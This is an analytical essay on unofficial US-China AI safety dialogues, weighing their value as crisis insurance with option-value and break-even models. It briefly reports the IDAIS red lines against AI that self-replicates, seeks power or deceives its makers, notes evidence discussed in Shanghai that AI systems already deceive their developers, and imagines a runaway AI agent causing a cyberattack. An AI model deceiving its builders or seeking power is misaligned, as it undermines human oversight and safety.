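# Unofficial AI safety dialogues as insurance against future crises

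## What unofficial scientist channels are, and which exist for AI

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings where scientists, former officials and company researchers from rival states, especially the United States and China, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Participants cannot make commitments on behalf of a government, and most meetings do not change policy. One defence of these dialogues is that they may still be useful later, either in an emergency, when governments have hours, days or weeks to understand something an AI system has done, or when both sides become willing to negotiate on a subject they had avoided.

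### Tracks, channels and back channels

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the 2024 meeting on AI between American and Chinese delegations in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reconstructs that meeting from the accounts of four people who were there.

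Track II means unofficial talks between experts, scientists or former officials who speak for themselves. American and Chinese specialists held a round of Track II talks on AI in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the Swiss meeting. The participants had close ties to their governments, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Those ties matter because such talks are of little use if no official listens to the participants.

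In Track 1.5 talks, some serving officials take part in a personal capacity alongside the experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports on one held in Beijing in August 2026, where people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks discussed AI and trade with an American group that included the Asia Society.

A channel is a group of people in rival states who know one another and can get in touch, whether or not they are meeting now. R. David Edelman, a former US official, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing belong to one. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) recounts that they shared a stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva that year, after seven years of dialogue between their institutions. Either could presumably contact the other again.

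A back channel is a private route by which governments pass messages outside normal diplomacy, sometimes through unofficial people. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described one in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report of September 2026. Direct talks between the two militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The American side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks at their summit in California in 2023. This is Beran's own account, and she is about to become president of an organisation that runs such dialogues. Restoring the talks also took many months, so the example is hardly any evidence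 of how back channels would work in an emergency.

### The dialogues as they stand in late 2026

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. The participants are specialists in national security technology, some of them former officials. They meet quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Their ninth meeting was in Munich in February 2024. By then, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams had agreed that AI weapons should respect the laws of war, in particular the duties to tell fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

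Their most tangible product is a glossary. The teams began with six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published, rather than trying to write common ones, to show where the same word means different things in Washington and Beijing. The glossary came out in August 2024 and was last updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Ryan Hass, who takes part for Brookings, says that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and that the dialogue then becomes more productive in steps. A single meeting could easily make the series look more or less productive than it is.

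Four computer scientists convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. Each meeting produces a public statement.

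In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. The Venice statement of September 2024, which Gardels reprinted at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, comes closest to addressing emergencies. It called on states to agree on preparations for advanced AI, whatever the pace of development, and on experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. It also proposed that developers prove to domestic authorities that their systems are safe, and that global funds pay for independent research on safety and verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants discussed evidence that AI systems already deceive the people who build them, and called for an international body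 to coordinate standards on red lines. China Focus counts five sessions, which would mean there was one besides these four.

The signatures may matter more than the texts for an argument about channels. Of the 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements, eleven signed all three, including two founders of the Safe AI Forum. So a core group dealt with one another three times within a year, and the others came once or twice. The Venice signatories included the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and a researcher at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. After the talks in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials, which shows that official and unofficial dialogue are not clearly separated in practice.

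Company staff also met Chinese experts more privately. In July and October 2023, the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened talks in Geneva where staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions. The public learned of the talks from press reports in January 2024. As far as outsiders know, the talks produced nothing beyond the discussions themselves.

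Two American organisations with long experience of China have included AI in broader dialogue series. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit involved in policy exchanges since 1972, runs several Track II dialogues. In October 2025, it and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened the eighth round of its digital economy dialogue in Beijing. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record for four days and produced a written text, the Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has a broad economics dialogue that includes AI. Scott Kennedy, the China specialist who takes part for CSIS, describes its benefit as knowledge of the other side's red lines and how it makes decisions, a benefit that produces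 no document.

AI has also become a topic in talks set up for other purposes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and two Chinese partners, one of them a state centre for nuclear security technology, have convened a Track II dialogue on nuclear security several times since 2018. The initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* reports that the delegations at the July 2026 meeting in Beijing discussed AI-driven cyberattacks on critical systems and agreed that humans must stay in the loop wherever nuclear facilities use AI.

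Participants disagree about whether a dialogue should aim for a public text. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't feel they have to reach a public consensus. IDAIS, by contrast, seeks a consensus and publishes it. Either approach can sustain a channel, but only the IDAIS approach gives outsiders something to inspect.

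Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. Between 2022 and the spring of 2024, there were eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI, and only two of them were about the safety and governance of the most capable systems. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of meeting, so they are at most weak evidence that the number of dialogues has risen.

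Who attends these dialogues matters as well as how many there are. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military people, with few technical experts and few people from industry. In a crisis, a retired general may know whom to call in Beijing but be unable to judge what a malfunctioning model is doing, while a computer scientist may have the opposite problem.

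### What the meetings are for

People defend these dialogues on several grounds and often conflate them. Some hold that dialogues change policy now. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says Track II statements informed later official negotiations. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that years of quiet Track II dialogue made the agreement possible. The dates fit, since Brookings had reported the same understanding among its experts that April. But Shanahan took part in such talks himself, and the order of events does not show whether the leaders needed the experts to reach their agreement.

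Edelman makes a more modest claim. He says that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues, so outsiders can hold them and work out where policies might overlap, and that governments keep "total deniability" if they dislike the result.

Others value the dialogues for their technical proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find topics with common ground. An article in China-US Focus praises past exchanges for clarifying terms, reviewing case studies and, especially, running simulations. But *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that participants in technical discussions could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what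 their own side's systems can do.

Proposals also need somebody to take them up, and a small poll by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, is discouraging on this point. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people active in Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks by feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix holes in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful on nearly everything. The poll is weak evidence, since it covered only thirteen people found through Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but the gap is a reason to be careful with proposals from people who have never had to get a government to agree to one.

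The insurance claim depends less on present results than either of these defences, so a year without a policy change or a usable proposal does not count against it. A channel that failed when somebody needed it, or that cost far more than its defenders suppose, would. This makes the claim easier to defend than the other two but also harder to check, because in a quiet year a good channel and a useless one look much the same from outside.

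### Who makes the insurance claim

Kennedy comes closest to making the insurance argument outright. He said in the KPBS report that Track IIs "can help redirect things and buy time, prepare the groundwork for new engagements", but that they cannot solve the giant problems on their own and need some government support on both sides to work at all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that experts can keep cooperating when relations sour and meeting becomes politically difficult for officials. Introducing a discussion among Track II veterans, Tsinghua CISS suggests that "maintaining channels of communication may itself become an important form of risk mitigation".

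All three are involved in such dialogues. Kennedy takes part in a CSIS dialogue, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative and CISS each co-organise one. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an early case for such meetings, also comes from insiders. It calls the meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and Fynn Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum. Insiders are best placed to know what a dialogue is good for, but they are also the least likely to say that it has no value.

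Two of the clearest calls for talking before a crisis concern official channels rather than unofficial dialogues. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS publication, Godek and Elmgren urge the two countries to develop communication channels "before they are needed in a crisis", by which they mean a standing mechanism between governments. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". They were responding to the official line for AI incidents that US officials announced in September 2026.

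Unofficial work partly overlaps with the mechanism Godek and Elmgren propose. Shared definitions come first on their list of what it should do, and the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary is a start on those. But a professor who knows a professor in Beijing cannot speak for a government, as an official on an incident line can. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". One can agree with Godek and Elmgren that contact has to exist before a crisis and still doubt that unofficial contact is enough.

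## The argument as insurance and as an option

The insurance claim promises nothing about this year's policy, but it does depend on four premises:

1. What a dialogue builds (contacts, trust, shared vocabulary) lasts until somebody needs it.
2. When somebody needs it, it reaches the people who decide and improves what they do.
3. Governments could not get the same thing in time by other means.
4. The premium, meaning everything spent to keep the channel alive, is small beside the best other use of the same resources.

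The argument fails if any one of its four premises is false. Experts from Washington and Beijing might meet for six years, then all retire or lose touch before an emergency comes. Or two professors might still reach each other within the hour and work out what a malfunctioning system is probably doing, but find that no official in either capital will take their calls. Officials might take the calls but have already heard the same news that morning through a government line. Or the channel might help, but less than the same money and experts' time would have helped elsewhere.

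The premise about other means has been challenged most lately, because many people now propose official mechanisms that would do part of what unofficial dialogues do. Godek and Elmgren modelled theirs on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a standing arrangement for the US and Chinese militaries to discuss safety at sea. They concluded that such talks can survive if they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something they want. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a suggestion by the industry analyst Paul Triolo that the two governments set up a crisis management mechanism and define red lines in it. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is another step towards official mechanisms. If any of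 these works, the value of an unofficial channel should be judged only by what it adds.

Defenders reply that officials are slow. China-US Focus writes that diplomacy in general may not keep up with the technology, and Brookings reports that its dialogue with Tsinghua could explore new issues before the governments had fully developed their positions. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits that dialogue with helping to prepare the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. Even if that's right, the officials might have managed without the help.

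### Insurance pays in bad times, an option in good ones

Unofficial AI safety dialogues can serve as a kind of insurance. A family pays for fire insurance every year and usually gets nothing back, but the policy covers them if the house burns down. Similarly, the dialogues provide a channel that can limit the damage in an emergency. For instance, an expert in California might use it to persuade an expert in Beijing that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and not from the US military.

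An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later, and it becomes valuable when an opportunity appears. Unofficial dialogues are like an option because, if both governments decide to negotiate about AI, a group that has already spent years arguing about definitions can start work the following week. Scott Kennedy of CSIS made both the insurance and the option arguments when he said that unofficial talks can buy time and also prepare new engagement.

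The insurance and option arguments have different weaknesses. In a crisis, it is easy to show that a new unofficial group would come too late, because nobody can build trust with strangers in the middle of an emergency. It is much harder to show that the members of an existing group would still be talking to each other, or that a minister dealing with the crisis would listen to them. In an opening, contact is easy and officials have time to listen. But it is harder to show that a new group would come too late, because an opening may last for months or years, and that may be long enough to assemble one or to work entirely through diplomats.

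"Insurance" also makes the dialogues sound more dependable than they are. An insurer signs a contract, holds reserves and can be sued if it refuses to pay, but no contract obliges a Chinese professor to answer a call in a crisis, or his government to let him. Insurers also set their prices from the records of thousands of fires, and there is no such record for AI emergencies.

A more serious problem is that the emergency may itself close the channel, whereas a house fire rarely puts the insurer out of business. An AI incident that frightens Washington and Beijing would probably also make each of them suspicious of citizens who talk to the other side, and governments have suspended even official contacts in past disputes. Brookings partly answers this objection by saying that mutual interest, not mutual trust, has sustained its dialogue through periods of high tension, because both capitals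 could see that AI might make unintended escalation more likely. An emergency would presumably increase that interest, but those periods were a much milder test than a crisis in which one side thinks the other may have attacked it.

Unreliable insurance also weakens the usual reason for buying insurance. People knowingly pay insurers more than they expect to get back because losing a house hurts far more than paying the premium. If the policy might not pay, they could lose both the house and the premium, which is worse than having had no policy. A dialogue costs a large government very little, so it could easily absorb the lost premium. The failure would be more serious if the government had relied on the dialogue and neglected to build an official line of communication.

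### Where option value comes from

The idea that flexibility has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied irreversible choices. The standard example is a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can still develop the land after learning more about what it is worth developed and what it is worth wild.

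Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model with two periods. Its option value is the difference between two quantities:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here "preserve" and "develop" stand for the benefits of each choice in the second period, and E means the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. The first quantity is the expected benefit if the owner waits to learn which future has arrived and then makes the better choice for it. The second is the expected benefit if the owner commits today to the choice that looks better on average. The first is never smaller, because choosing with the facts does at least as well on average as choosing without them. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used only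 the averages and so left out the value of waiting to learn.

For a dialogue, closing the channel corresponds to developing the land. In an invented example, the channel will bring a net gain of $10 million next year if the two governments want to talk, which has a 10% chance, and a net loss of $2 million if they don't. The average is a loss of $0.8 million, so a funder who had to commit today would close the channel and get zero. A funder who could wait to find out would run it only if the governments wanted to talk, for an expected gain of 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, which is the option value.

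That doesn't settle whether to keep the channel, because a channel costs money to maintain, while leaving land wild costs almost nothing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the environmental option value from the one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment, which Fisher had argued were equivalent. The environmental version measures what learning is worth given that the owner has preserved the land, while the Dixit-Pindyck version measures the net value of preserving it. In the example, the environmental value is $1 million whatever this year's upkeep costs. The net value is $0.6 million if upkeep is $0.4 million, and zero if upkeep is $1.5 million, because the funder should then close the channel. Anyone who says that a dialogue "has option value" has claimed only the environmental value, which is never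 negative and so can be claimed for almost anything. The case for funding a dialogue depends on its net value.

Option value also disappears under some conditions. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If a funder will know no more next year than today about whether the governments want to talk, waiting to find out gains nothing. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* examines investments that the owner can freely undo and finds that uncertainty does not affect their timing. By the same reasoning, if anybody could set up a working channel in a week and drop it at no loss, there would be no point in maintaining one through the quiet years.

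Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong laboratory support for Henry's main prediction, that people who expect better information later will take a less irreversible position now. So the theory describes how people behave as well as how they ought to. But it can't be used to determine whether closing a particular dialogue is irreversible, and the answer is probably "partly". The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* stresses that reversibility is a matter of degree and that waiting has its own disadvantages, since benefits shrink with delay and opportunities pass. This could count against a dialogue, because experts who save their standing with officials for a future opening may fail to use it for an agreement that was available this year.

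### The laid-up ship

The shipping model in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) fits a channel better than the wild land example does, because its option costs money to hold. Freight rates rise and fall unpredictably, and when they are low, a shipowner can keep sailing at a loss, lay the ship up, or scrap it. A laid-up ship earns nothing and still needs maintenance, but the owner can return it to service when rates recover instead of building a new one. Lay-up makes sense only if maintenance costs less than sailing and reactivation costs less than replacement. Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou describe lay-up as a common response to shipping slumps that lets firms limit their losses, at some cost, without giving up ships in a bad market.

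Each term of the model has a counterpart in a dialogue:

| The ship | The dialogue |
|---|---|
| Freight rate | How much the two governments want what the experts can offer |
| Cost of sailing | Cost of a full series of meetings |
| Cost of laying up | Effort of winding the series down without offending anyone |
| Maintenance while laid up | Upkeep: the least activity that keeps the channel usable |
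| Rust | Retirements, fading trust, outdated technical knowledge |
| Cost of reactivation | Money and time to get the same people meeting again |
| Cost of a new ship, and time to build it | Finding new people, earning trust, agreeing on terms from nothing |
| Scrap value | What is left if the series ends: published texts, and experts with free time |

*Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal 2001) gives numbers for a simpler version, in which a firm only chooses between running and standing idle. The firm pays 20 a year to run, 144 to start and 144 to stop. In a fairly steady market, it should keep running until its yearly income falls to about 10.9, just over half its running costs. Once idle, it should not restart until income reaches about 31.9. In a more volatile market, the two thresholds are further apart, at 7.5 and 48.8. If starting and stopping cost only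 1 each, the thresholds in the steady market are much closer, at 18.9 and 21.2.

The model supports people who defend a dialogue through its unproductive years. When restarting is expensive and the future is volatile, a firm can rationally run at a loss for a long time, although it should still stop if its income falls far enough. US-China relations are certainly volatile. But part of the reason to keep going is the cost of stopping, and ending a series of seminars costs very little. The high restart threshold also weakens the case for founding new dialogues, because a funder who has none should wait for more than the first sign of official interest.

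*Fuel Cells in Shipping* (Sødal, 2003) considers ships that run on fuel cells, a technology that hardly anyone had tried at that scale. High-temperature cells degrade each time their temperature changes and can take hours or days to warm up, so it's best to keep them near operating temperature even when idle. The analysis therefore allows for higher running costs after a lay-up, and for a limit on the number of lay-ups. A group of people may well be more like a fuel cell than a diesel engine in how it responds to being shut down. An expert whose funder has dropped him once, or whose government has once told him to stop, may come back more guarded, and may not come back at all after a second suspension. If so, maintaining a channel requires a small regular meeting, not just a list of contacts.

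A dialogue channel differs from a ship in a few ways. It has at least two owners instead of one, and either can end it without asking the other. Demand for a dialogue is also harder to judge, because nobody publishes an equivalent of freight rates. Organisers whose jobs depend on a series also have a strong incentive to call it dormant when it has ended for good.

In the model's terms, the International Dialogues on AI Safety are a ship that is sailing, because they hold full meetings. But readiness for a future occasion justifies only the cost of upkeep. To defend the whole budget, someone would have to argue either that the channel would become unusable with anything less than full meetings, or that the meetings bring enough benefit now to cover the extra cost. The first claim might be true, but it would need evidence from dialogue series that tried to keep a channel open with less.

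### A break-even rule

It is easier to see how the premises combine if they are written as numbers. Call an emergency or an opening an "occasion", and let:

- p be the chance of an occasion in any one year
- s be the chance that the channel still works when the occasion comes
- r be the chance that a working channel then reaches the people who decide
- B be the benefit if it does, over having no channel
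- c be the yearly cost

The channel is worth more than it costs if

p × s × r × B > c

In the rule, s covers whether contacts last, r covers whether they reach anyone who matters, and B includes how much they improve the decision. B also accounts for the availability of other means, because it includes only what the channel adds to what governments would have managed anyway. The rule leaves out the premise about the best other use of the money, which needs a separate comparison.

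These invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose the channel costs $1 million a year, an occasion to use it has a 5% chance of arising each year, the channel has a 50% chance of still working, and a working channel has a 20% chance of reaching decision-makers. The three chances multiply to 0.5%, so B must exceed $200 million to justify the cost.

Another calculation gives the same figure. With a 5% chance each year, an occasion arises about once every 20 years, so the funder spends $20 million per occasion. A channel both works and gets through on only one occasion in ten, so each success takes 200 years and costs $200 million on average.

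If the occasion is an emergency, and the crisis cuts the chance that the channel still works from 50% to 5%, B must exceed $2 billion and the average wait for a success is 2,000 years. No funder will learn from experience whether this is a good bet, so the estimates of s and r have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of older channels on other subjects.

B includes only the damage that the channel would avert and that embassies, hotlines and common sense would not, so $2 billion is a harder threshold to meet than it may seem beside the total damage from a war or a large cyberattack. If a crisis would cost $100 billion, the channel has to reduce that loss by 2% when it gets through, or by 0.2% in the version with the 50% chance. Neither figure seems absurd to me as an estimate of what good advice could do at the right moment, but it would only be a guess.

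One channel can serve both kinds of occasion for a single premium, so a defender may add the two expected benefits together. With the same invented chances, suppose the channel would be worth $150 million in an opening and $1 billion in an emergency. The opening then contributes $0.75 million a year and the emergency $0.5 million, which together cover the $1 million annual cost, though neither does alone. But a defender may not combine the large benefit of the emergency with the good survival odds of the opening. That would value the emergency at $5 million a year, ten times too much. The mistake is easy to make because everyone's experience of whether the other side returns calls comes from ordinary years.

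### When rebuilding takes too long

The value a standing channel adds also depends on how quickly somebody could build a new one. Sødal's shipping models allow for a similar lag between the decision to invest and the start of operations. If a new group needs two years to become useful and an opening lasts one year, a group founded on the first day of the opening would be ready a year after it ended. The whole benefit would then come from the standing channel.

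Suppose next that the benefit of having a channel throughout an opening is $500 million, spread evenly over its length. In the one-year opening, the standing channel adds all $500 million, well above the $200 million that the rule requires. If the opening lasts five years, a new group misses only the first two, and the standing channel adds $200 million, which is just break-even. If a new group needs only two months and the opening lasts a year, the standing channel adds about $83 million and fails the test. (The funder also saves the cost of building the new group, which helps a little in the last two cases.)

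The argument is therefore strongest when openings are short and come without warning. If both governments announce a summit six months ahead, organisers can start preparing early, which shortens the delay once the opening comes.

### The objection from huge stakes

Some people think advanced AI could kill millions of people or more. If they are right, B is enormous, and the rule seems to justify any dialogue that has any chance of working. If B is $1 trillion, the invented channel is worth $5 billion a year with the 50% survival chance and $500 million with the 5% chance, and it costs $1 million.

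But nearly everything else passes this test too. A $1 million series of dinners for AI executives would pass if it had one chance in 100,000 each year of averting the same loss. The test therefore doesn't help a funder with a limited budget, or a scientist with limited free time, choose between projects.

Comparing uses of the same resources avoids this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending $1 million a year on training staff for the official incident channel would raise the chance that governments avert the loss in an emergency by two percentage points. At a 5% yearly chance of an emergency, that is worth $1 billion a year. The unofficial channel is worth five times as much if it has a 50% chance of surviving the crisis, but only half as much if that chance is 5%. These ratios stay the same whether the stakes are $1 billion or $100 trillion, because B multiplies both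 sides. Huge stakes are therefore a reason to spend more on the problem as a whole, but they don't help decide whether to spend it on a dialogue.

Huge stakes also increase the expected harm from a dialogue's risks, such as the leaks of dangerous knowledge that IAPS warns about. If a dialogue had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss as large as the one it was meant to avert, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. The channel with the 50% survival chance would still have an expected net benefit of $4 billion. The one with the 5% chance would do more harm than good, even if it cost nothing to run.

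Organisers can lower the risk by choosing their topics. The technical subjects that IAPS lists for dialogues include safety methods that do little to make AI systems more capable. But this caution makes the dialogues less useful in an emergency. An expert judging whether the other side's account of a malfunctioning system is plausible would want to know a good deal about how that side builds and tests its systems, and a careful organiser keeps some of that off the agenda.

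## How contacts, trust and shared vocabulary form and fade

The insurance argument holds only if the products of a dialogue last until they are needed and are hard to replace quickly. Contacts, trust and shared vocabulary differ in both respects. A glossary from 2008 is still readable today, but a telephone number from 2008 is probably useless, and a friendship from that time may or may not have lasted.

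### Contacts and where they lead

To use a contact, an expert needs to know how to reach the person, what they understand, and which officials they can reach. An address book provides only the first. Better evidence of a useful contact would be a recent reply, technical work that others can judge, and an occasion when the person took a question to an official and brought back an answer. Outsiders hardly ever see such an exchange, so they tend to count names instead.

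Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists its 14 team members, which gives an unusually detailed view of one set of contacts. Two work at the National University of Defense Technology, and two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University. Most of the others specialise in security, law or international relations. An American who knew this group could ask good questions about Chinese military thinking, but only one member has a post in a plainly technical department, and none works for an AI company.

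The membership seems fairly stable. Brookings (2025) credited the series with "consistent teams" on both sides. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds since October 2019, and its five authors all belonged to the 2024 glossary team. But these people kept meeting, so their record doesn't show how long contacts last after meetings stop.

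Contacts lapse when people retire, change posts, or lose access while staying in the same post. Of the five American scientists who compiled a Chinese-English nuclear glossary in 2008, three had already retired or taken emeritus posts. A retired physicist keeps his expertise and may be freer to talk, but the officials he knows are retiring too. An American expert whose friends in government all served under President Biden could have lost much of her access without changing jobs, because most of them left in January 2025.

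Small yearly losses add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person has a 10% chance every year of retiring, moving or losing access. A route from an American expert through a Chinese expert to a Chinese official depends on all three people, so it has a 73% chance of lasting one year, 21% for five years and 4% for ten. But with ten experts on each side, there is a 97% chance that at least one remains on each side after ten years, even though any particular pair has only a 12% chance of both remaining.

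The group calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another. Larger groups therefore protect well against retirements, but poorly against political decisions that affect every member at once. If Beijing told all its scholars to stop talking to Americans, for example, ten contacts would be lost as easily as one.

### Getting results to officials

People who keep in touch with the other side may still have little influence on their own governments. Researchers on Track II call the movement of ideas from participants to governments "transfer". Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, divides the process into three stages: participants change their own views, their ideas spread to a wider circle at home, and governments take them up. Kaye drew on interviews and her own experience of such dialogues,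 and found that they influenced participants more than policy.

Her stages suggest why continuity matters. Somebody who attends a single meeting may change his mind, but he takes home little that he could defend to sceptical colleagues. Esra Çuhadar's *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) compares unofficial Israeli-Palestinian work on water and on Jerusalem to see how its results reached the official negotiations. Case studies like these can show how an idea reached a minister, but a funder can't use them to estimate what share of contacts will still work after five quiet years.

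Close ties to government help transfer and are compatible with unofficial status. Guest and colleagues use the scholar Peter Jones's account of Track II, in which participants may have close professional contacts in government as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. But the meetings can damage those ties. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as improperly engaging with an adversary, which could hurt their careers, and that officials may resent what looks like unauthorised foreign policy. An expert who gains contacts in Beijing could therefore lose influence in Washington.

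### Trust in a person and trust in a government

Suppose a professor in Beijing tells an American colleague that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent. The colleague has to judge whether the professor is honest, whether he has the expertise to know, and whether his government has told him the truth, since an honest expert can unknowingly repeat a lie.

Trust in someone's honesty, in their competence and in their government rests on different evidence. Participants in a dialogue show honesty by volunteering unwelcome facts that events later confirm, for instance that a proposal they like has no support in their own capital. They show competence by making technical judgements that turn out to be right. Trust in a government depends on whether it keeps its agreements, which the participants can't control.

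This distinction clarifies R. David Edelman's remark that mutual interest, not mutual trust, underlies the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. In the Brookings interview, he explained that the two countries do not trust one another "at the governmental level". He did not say that the participants distrust each other, and they could hardly have completed 14 rounds if they had assumed the other side was lying.

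Edelman's remark is still a problem for the insurance argument, because the meetings didn't create the mutual interest. Both governments would worry about AI even if the dialogue had never existed, and a new group could draw on the same worry. Personal trust is the asset that depends on past meetings, so anyone who defends the dialogue as insurance has to show that this trust justifies continuing the meetings.

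Guest and colleagues based their advice on building trust on comparable past events, the Track II literature and their own experience. They recommend time for socialising, confidentiality about who said what, and a clear understanding of how little influence each participant has over his own institution. Without that understanding, a researcher who argues for caution in the meeting but loses the argument at his company might seem dishonest when the company releases a risky system. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average, which may limit what they can say. When such a participant repeats the official position, his American counterparts learn about the government's views but very little about his own.

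Personal trust probably fades slowly, because people remember for decades who misled them. Raymond Aubrac's friendship with Ho Chi Minh was still useful in 1967, more than 20 years after it began. Trust in someone's competence fades faster in a field that changes quickly. An AI researcher who left the field before ChatGPT appeared may still be honest, but others shouldn't rely on him to explain what a malfunctioning agent is doing now.

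Trust between governments can collapse suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI. Kimmel recalls that Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which stopped the military talks, also led China to suspend talks on law enforcement and climate change.

### The same people or new ones

Guest and colleagues describe a trade-off for organisers between high turnover, which lets more people meet, and repeated meetings of the same people, which build stronger relationships. They expect the right balance to vary from case to case.

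Bringing in new participants creates more contacts, but each pair meets less often. In a hypothetical dialogue, ten Americans and ten Chinese attend each of five meetings. If the same people always come, the series creates 100 American-Chinese pairs, and each pair meets five times. If newcomers replace half of each side at every meeting after the first, and nobody who leaves comes back, the series creates 400 pairs, but the average pair meets only 1.25 times.

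The 100 stronger pairs look better for an emergency, since an official deciding within hours needs somebody whose judgement an adviser already trusts. But 400 acquaintances could be more useful during a diplomatic opening, when governments may need people who know about cyberattacks, biology, law and chips, and there would be time to turn some of the acquaintances into working relationships.

Keeping a stable core of participants while rotating the others provides some continuity and some turnover. The International Dialogues on AI Safety already look a bit like this. A core of only eminent people would be easier to defend to funders, but it would probably be gone within a decade or so. Organisers can also prepare successors before anyone retires. The Tsinghua glossary team included a project manager and research assistants alongside the professors and colonels, and those junior members could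 still be working in 20 years.

### Words that do not match

Two groups share a vocabulary when each can predict what the other means by a word, even if they would define it differently. One way to test this would be to give American and Chinese participants descriptions of ten AI failures and ask which ones count as "loss of control". If each side could predict the other's answers, they would share the vocabulary in the sense that matters for a crisis.

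The first difficulty with shared vocabulary is the word "safety". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Tsinghua CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title of China's AI governance framework and as "security" in the centre's own name.

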